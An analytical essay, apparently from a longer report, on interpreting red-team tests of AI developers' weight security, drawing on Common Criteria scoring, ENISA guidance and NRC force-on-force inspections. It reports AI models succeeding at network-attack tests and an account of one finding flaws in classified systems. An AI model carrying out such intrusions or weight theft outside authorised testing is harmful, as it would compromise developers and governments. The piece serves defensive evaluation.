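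Herley's main worry is that lists of security measures can only grow, because a new attack can justify adding a measure but no observation can justify removing one. He cites a calculation that someone who followed the standard advice and used a different 40-bit password for each of 100 accounts would have to remember 4,525 random bits, about as much as the first 1,362 places of pi. Red-team exercises could have the same effect on AI developers, since every exercise produces findings and new controls but none identifies a control the developer could drop.

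As a partial solution, Herley suggests stating the conditions under which a measure should make a visible difference. A developer could build a replica of its network and run an AI attacker against it 50 times with two-person approval switched on and 50 times with it off. If the attacker stole the weights equally often, that would be good evidence that two-person approval doesn't help in those conditions. But Herley points out that some measures matter only when another has failed. Lifeboats, for example, make no difference to passengers until the ship sinks. So the developer would have to repeat the comparison with its main defence already broken.

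Herley also warns against conditions so vague that nobody can show they have been met, such as "a sufficiently motivated attacker". The word "likely" in RAND's security levels is vague in the same way.

*Practicing a Science of Security* (Spring, Moore and Pym, 2017) is a reply to a later paper by Herley and the computer scientist Paul van Oorschot. Spring and colleagues agree with much of that paper's practical advice but think it relies on an outdated view of science, in which researchers make general statements and try to refute them. Meteorologists can't create controlled hurricanes and astrophysicists can't set off supernovae, yet both do science. Spring and colleagues recommend structured observation, several kinds of evidence, and explanations of the mechanism behind a result. They also argue that refuting evidence isn't always definitive. In a weight protection test, for example,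 a red team might succeed only because the dummy file had weaker protection than the real one.

Knowing why a defence works can justify a broader conclusion than a series of passes. Suppose engineers measure a hardware limit of 0.25 megabits per second on a data centre's only outgoing connection, and confirm that no software can raise it. They can then predict how long attackers would need to send out a terabyte over that connection, even attackers far better than any they have tested. Fifty-nine passes wouldn't justify this prediction if nobody knew why the attacks had failed.

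The attacker may still find a way around the limit. In *SoK*, a review of how people reason about software security, Böhme (2024) notes that attackers routinely exploit weaknesses in that reasoning, despite credible assurances that the relevant bugs are absent. Engineers can use the mechanism to argue that a route is closed, and a red team can look for routes they forgot. Herley's advice is more useful for the criterion itself. The organisers should make the claim specific enough that everyone would agree a particular theft had disproved it.

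### Rating the attack instead of the team

Common Criteria, an international system for certifying the security of computer products, connects a test result to a stated attacker. Evaluators look for attacks that work and calculate how capable an attacker must be to carry out each one. They do this by assigning points for five factors set out in their manual, *CEM:2022* (2022).

| Factor | Fewest points | Most points |
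|---|---|---|
| Time to find the flaw and carry out the attack | 0 for up to a day | 19 for more than six months |
| Expertise | 0 for a layman | 8 for experts in several fields |
| Knowledge of the product | 0 for public information | 11 for secrets that only a few people know |
| Opportunity | 0 for unlimited access | 10 for at least a month of access, or at least 100 samples of the product |
| Equipment | 0 for standard tools | 9 for several kinds of custom-made equipment |

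An attack that scores up to 9 points needs only a "Basic" attacker. A score of 10 to 13 needs an "Enhanced-Basic" attacker, 14 to 19 a "Moderate" one, and 20 to 24 a "High" one. A score of 25 or more is "Beyond High". A product that claims to resist High attackers fails if the evaluators find even one successful attack that scores 24 or less.

Suppose, with some details invented, that the sample team took just under a month to prepare and carry out its route to reading the weights (4 points). It needed an expert (6) but only public information and standard tools (0 each), and it was inside the network for between a day and a month (4). The total is 14, so a Moderate attacker could do the same. The developer could still claim to resist Enhanced-Basic attackers, but not Moderate or High ones. If the work had taken two weeks, the total would be 12, and the developer could not claim to resist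 Enhanced-Basic attackers either.

Unlike a plain pass or fail, this method shows when a much weaker attacker could have succeeded. If a very strong team succeeds with a simple trick, the score is low, and the developer can't dismiss the loss by pointing out how good the team was.

However, the scale stops too early for model weights. One expert (6 points) who works for more than six months (19) reaches 25 points with public information, unlimited access and standard tools. That attack is rated Beyond High, so a product vulnerable to it could still get the top grade, and the evaluators would report the attack as a "residual vulnerability". An OC4 attacker has 100 people and a year, so it could carry out many attacks that a product with the top Common Criteria grade may still allow.

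Common Criteria also says that its point values are "not mathematically proven" and may need adjusting for different technology. It notes that one flaw can make another easier to exploit, so several difficult attacks may combine into an easier one. Its vulnerability analysis leaves out weaknesses in the encryption algorithms themselves, which an intelligence agency might know about.

Evaluators of smartcards, such as the chips in bank cards, have adapted the method. *Application of attack potential to smartcards and similar devices* (2025), guidance from the EU cybersecurity agency ENISA, notes that an evaluator is unlikely to spend more than three months attacking a card. At the end, the evaluator estimates how long the easiest attack would take, which can be longer than the time spent on it. To claim an attack time of more than four months, the evaluator must justify the extrapolation with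 measurements, not just intuition.

A red team that runs out of time could do the same. If it had tried a quarter of all possible passwords in three weeks, it could reasonably estimate that trying them all would take 12 weeks. A team that merely felt close to a breakthrough couldn't give an estimate. When ENISA's ratings are set, the card's developer can challenge the evaluator's figures, and the certification body decides if they can't agree.

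ENISA scores the effort of inventing an attack separately from the effort of repeating it on another smart card. If the first attack reveals a master key that every card shares, repeating it adds no points. Stolen weights are like that master key because the thief can give copies to people who did none of the work.

ENISA also considers how long the secret stays valuable. If a card holds only its owner's keys and the bank cancels them within days of a reported loss, an attack that takes a week is not practical. But if the card holds a key for the whole system, an attack may be worthwhile even if it takes a year. Since nobody can cancel stolen weights, organisers should compare the time an attack takes with how long the model will be worth stealing.

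### One nuclear exercise or two

The NRC's staff and commissioners disagreed in 2026 about how many force-on-force exercises an inspection should include. At the start of the year, the agency went from running two exercises at each plant every three years to running one and watching another that the plant ran. In February its staff asked to go back to running two.

In their paper to the commissioners, the NRC staff argued that a single exercise may end quickly, involve few of the guards or test only a narrow line of attack. Artificial features such as time-outs may also influence inspectors' conclusions too much when there is only one exercise. A second exercise would show how the guards respond to a different attack and provide a backup if bad weather or a mistake ruined the first.

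The NRC's record supports the argument for a spare exercise. Five of its 106 exercises from 2023 to 2025 were indeterminate, so about one in 21 inspections with a single exercise would produce no clear result. With two exercises, both would be indeterminate in only about one inspection in 450 if the problems were independent, although a storm could easily ruin both.

The second exercise also takes little extra effort, because the mock attackers, laser gear and military advisers are already at the plant. The staff estimated that dropping it would save about 32 of the 144 to 208 inspection hours.

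Some in the industry said the existing arrangement gave the NRC enough opportunity to judge a plant, and saw the proposal as a step backwards that would increase oversight. Others preferred two exercises in one visit over two separate inspections.

The commissioners kept one exercise per inspection, "consistent with current practice", and the NRC memo recording their decision contains no other reason. For now, inspectors will still see two exercises in each cycle, because they also watch the one the plant runs. Nuclear News reported that only the plant's own exercise will remain after 2028.

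A second exercise adds less statistical evidence than one might hope. Two passes raise the lower bound from 5% to 22%, which is still very low. If there are ten routes and the second exercise tests a new one, the chance that all the untested routes hold rises from 39% to 43%. The staff still had the better case, because the extra exercise costs little and protects against a wasted visit.

The commissioners also told the agency to adjust its oversight promptly if plants' performance declined significantly, but a decline will be hard to notice with so few exercises. Suppose the NRC sees 18 exercises a year and 3% end in a loss. If the loss rate doubled to 6%, there would still be a 33% chance of a year with no losses.

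An AI developer's test has similar economics. Once the organisers have hired a team, agreed the rules and built the dummy files, a second attack from a different starting point costs much less than the first, so it would be a waste to stop after one attempt.

### AI attackers and results that expire

Human teams would take more than 13 years to carry out the 59 attacks. Having GPT-6.2 Astra carry them out on a replica would cost about $9,900, based on the model's median price on AISI's Zero Energy range.

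A single run can also be misleading. Claude Mythos Preview succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts at AISI's 32-step network attack. If its true success rate was 30%, someone who ran the test once would have had a 70% chance of seeing it fail and might have concluded that the network was safe. They would have needed nine runs to have at least a 95% chance of seeing one or more successes.

Runs of a single model share the same blind spots, as do repeated attacks by one human team. Organisers should therefore use several models and vary their instructions and starting points.

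The same progress in AI also makes old results outdated. Shah (2026) reports in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* that a newer version doubled that success rate to 6 in 10 only a month after Mythos Preview's launch. According to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack*, the jump was large enough to make it uncertain whether forecasts can be reliable.

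The rise from 3 successes to 6 is not conclusive by itself. If the two versions were equally good, the newer one would still get at least six of the nine successes in their 20 runs about 18% of the time. The results on Zero Energy are much clearer. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every run, while GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12, though a setup error helped it somewhat. By the same formula used for passes, 12 successes in a row imply that the attacker's success rate is at least 78%. A developer with a similar network could have had a perfect record against GPT-5.6 Sol, which would not have predicted how the network would do against the newer model.

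The Associated Press' *Anthropic's Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says* (June 2026) quotes an unnamed official as saying that Mythos found flaws in highly secure government systems within hours during a test with intelligence agencies. These systems had presumably passed earlier security checks.

Senator Mark Warner had made a stronger claim at a hearing on 11 June, where he said that, according to the head of the NSA, the model "broke into almost all of our classified systems, not in weeks but in hours". The official who spoke to Associated Press said that finding the flaws within hours didn't mean the model could exploit them in that time. The Next Web stressed that this was a red-team exercise and that nobody had claimed a real system was compromised. Neither the agencies nor Anthropic published the results, so outsiders can't tell which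 account is closer to the truth. The two accounts also describe different loss events. The defences lost within hours if finding a flaw counts as a loss, but the only public evidence that the model got in is Warner's secondhand report.

Restricting one powerful model would not keep old test passes valid. More than 100 cybersecurity experts and executives wrote to the administration that Anthropic's Mythos models were "quite good" at finding and exploiting flaws but "not uniquely good at these tasks". If they are right, an attacker who can't get Mythos can use another model for the same tasks.

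A test result should therefore have an expiry date. It should expire early if, for example, a new model does much better on standard hacking tests than the one the red team used, or the developer makes a major change to its network, such as adding a data centre that holds the weights. The three-year cycle that regulators use for banks and nuclear plants would be far too slow. A developer could rerun the AI attacks on its replica whenever a much stronger model appears, and repeat the live exercise every year.

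A failed test doesn't go out of date the way a pass does. Attackers are unlikely to get worse, so a route that worked last year should still work unless the developer has closed it.

### The strongest wording for one pass

An honest statement about a single pass describes what happened, in the past tense, and names the attacker, the loss event, the limits and the date. For the sample exercise, with invented details about the team, the organisers could write:

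Over 58 hours in November 2026, ten outside professionals with a budget of $1 million and access to GPT-6.2 Astra tried to steal one model's weights from the developer's main cluster. They read the weights and exported 540 gigabytes of the 1-terabyte total before defenders cut the connection. The team had no inside help and no unpublished software flaws to exploit, and did not attempt physical theft or bribery. This result lapses after 12 months, or sooner if the network changes substantially or a much stronger AI attacker appears.

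An official who adds a prediction, such as "we think the developer would probably stop a similar team again", is making a judgement and should publish the reasons for it. These include what the official believed before the test and how often the same team has beaten other developers. To extend the prediction to all OC3 attackers, the official would also need evidence about insiders and about attacks that last for months.

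The developer will probably prefer a shorter statement. "We withstood a government red team" would be true under the full-copy rule, but readers would not guess that the red team had extracted more than half the file. "We meet SL3" would include a claim about insiders, which the test did not cover.
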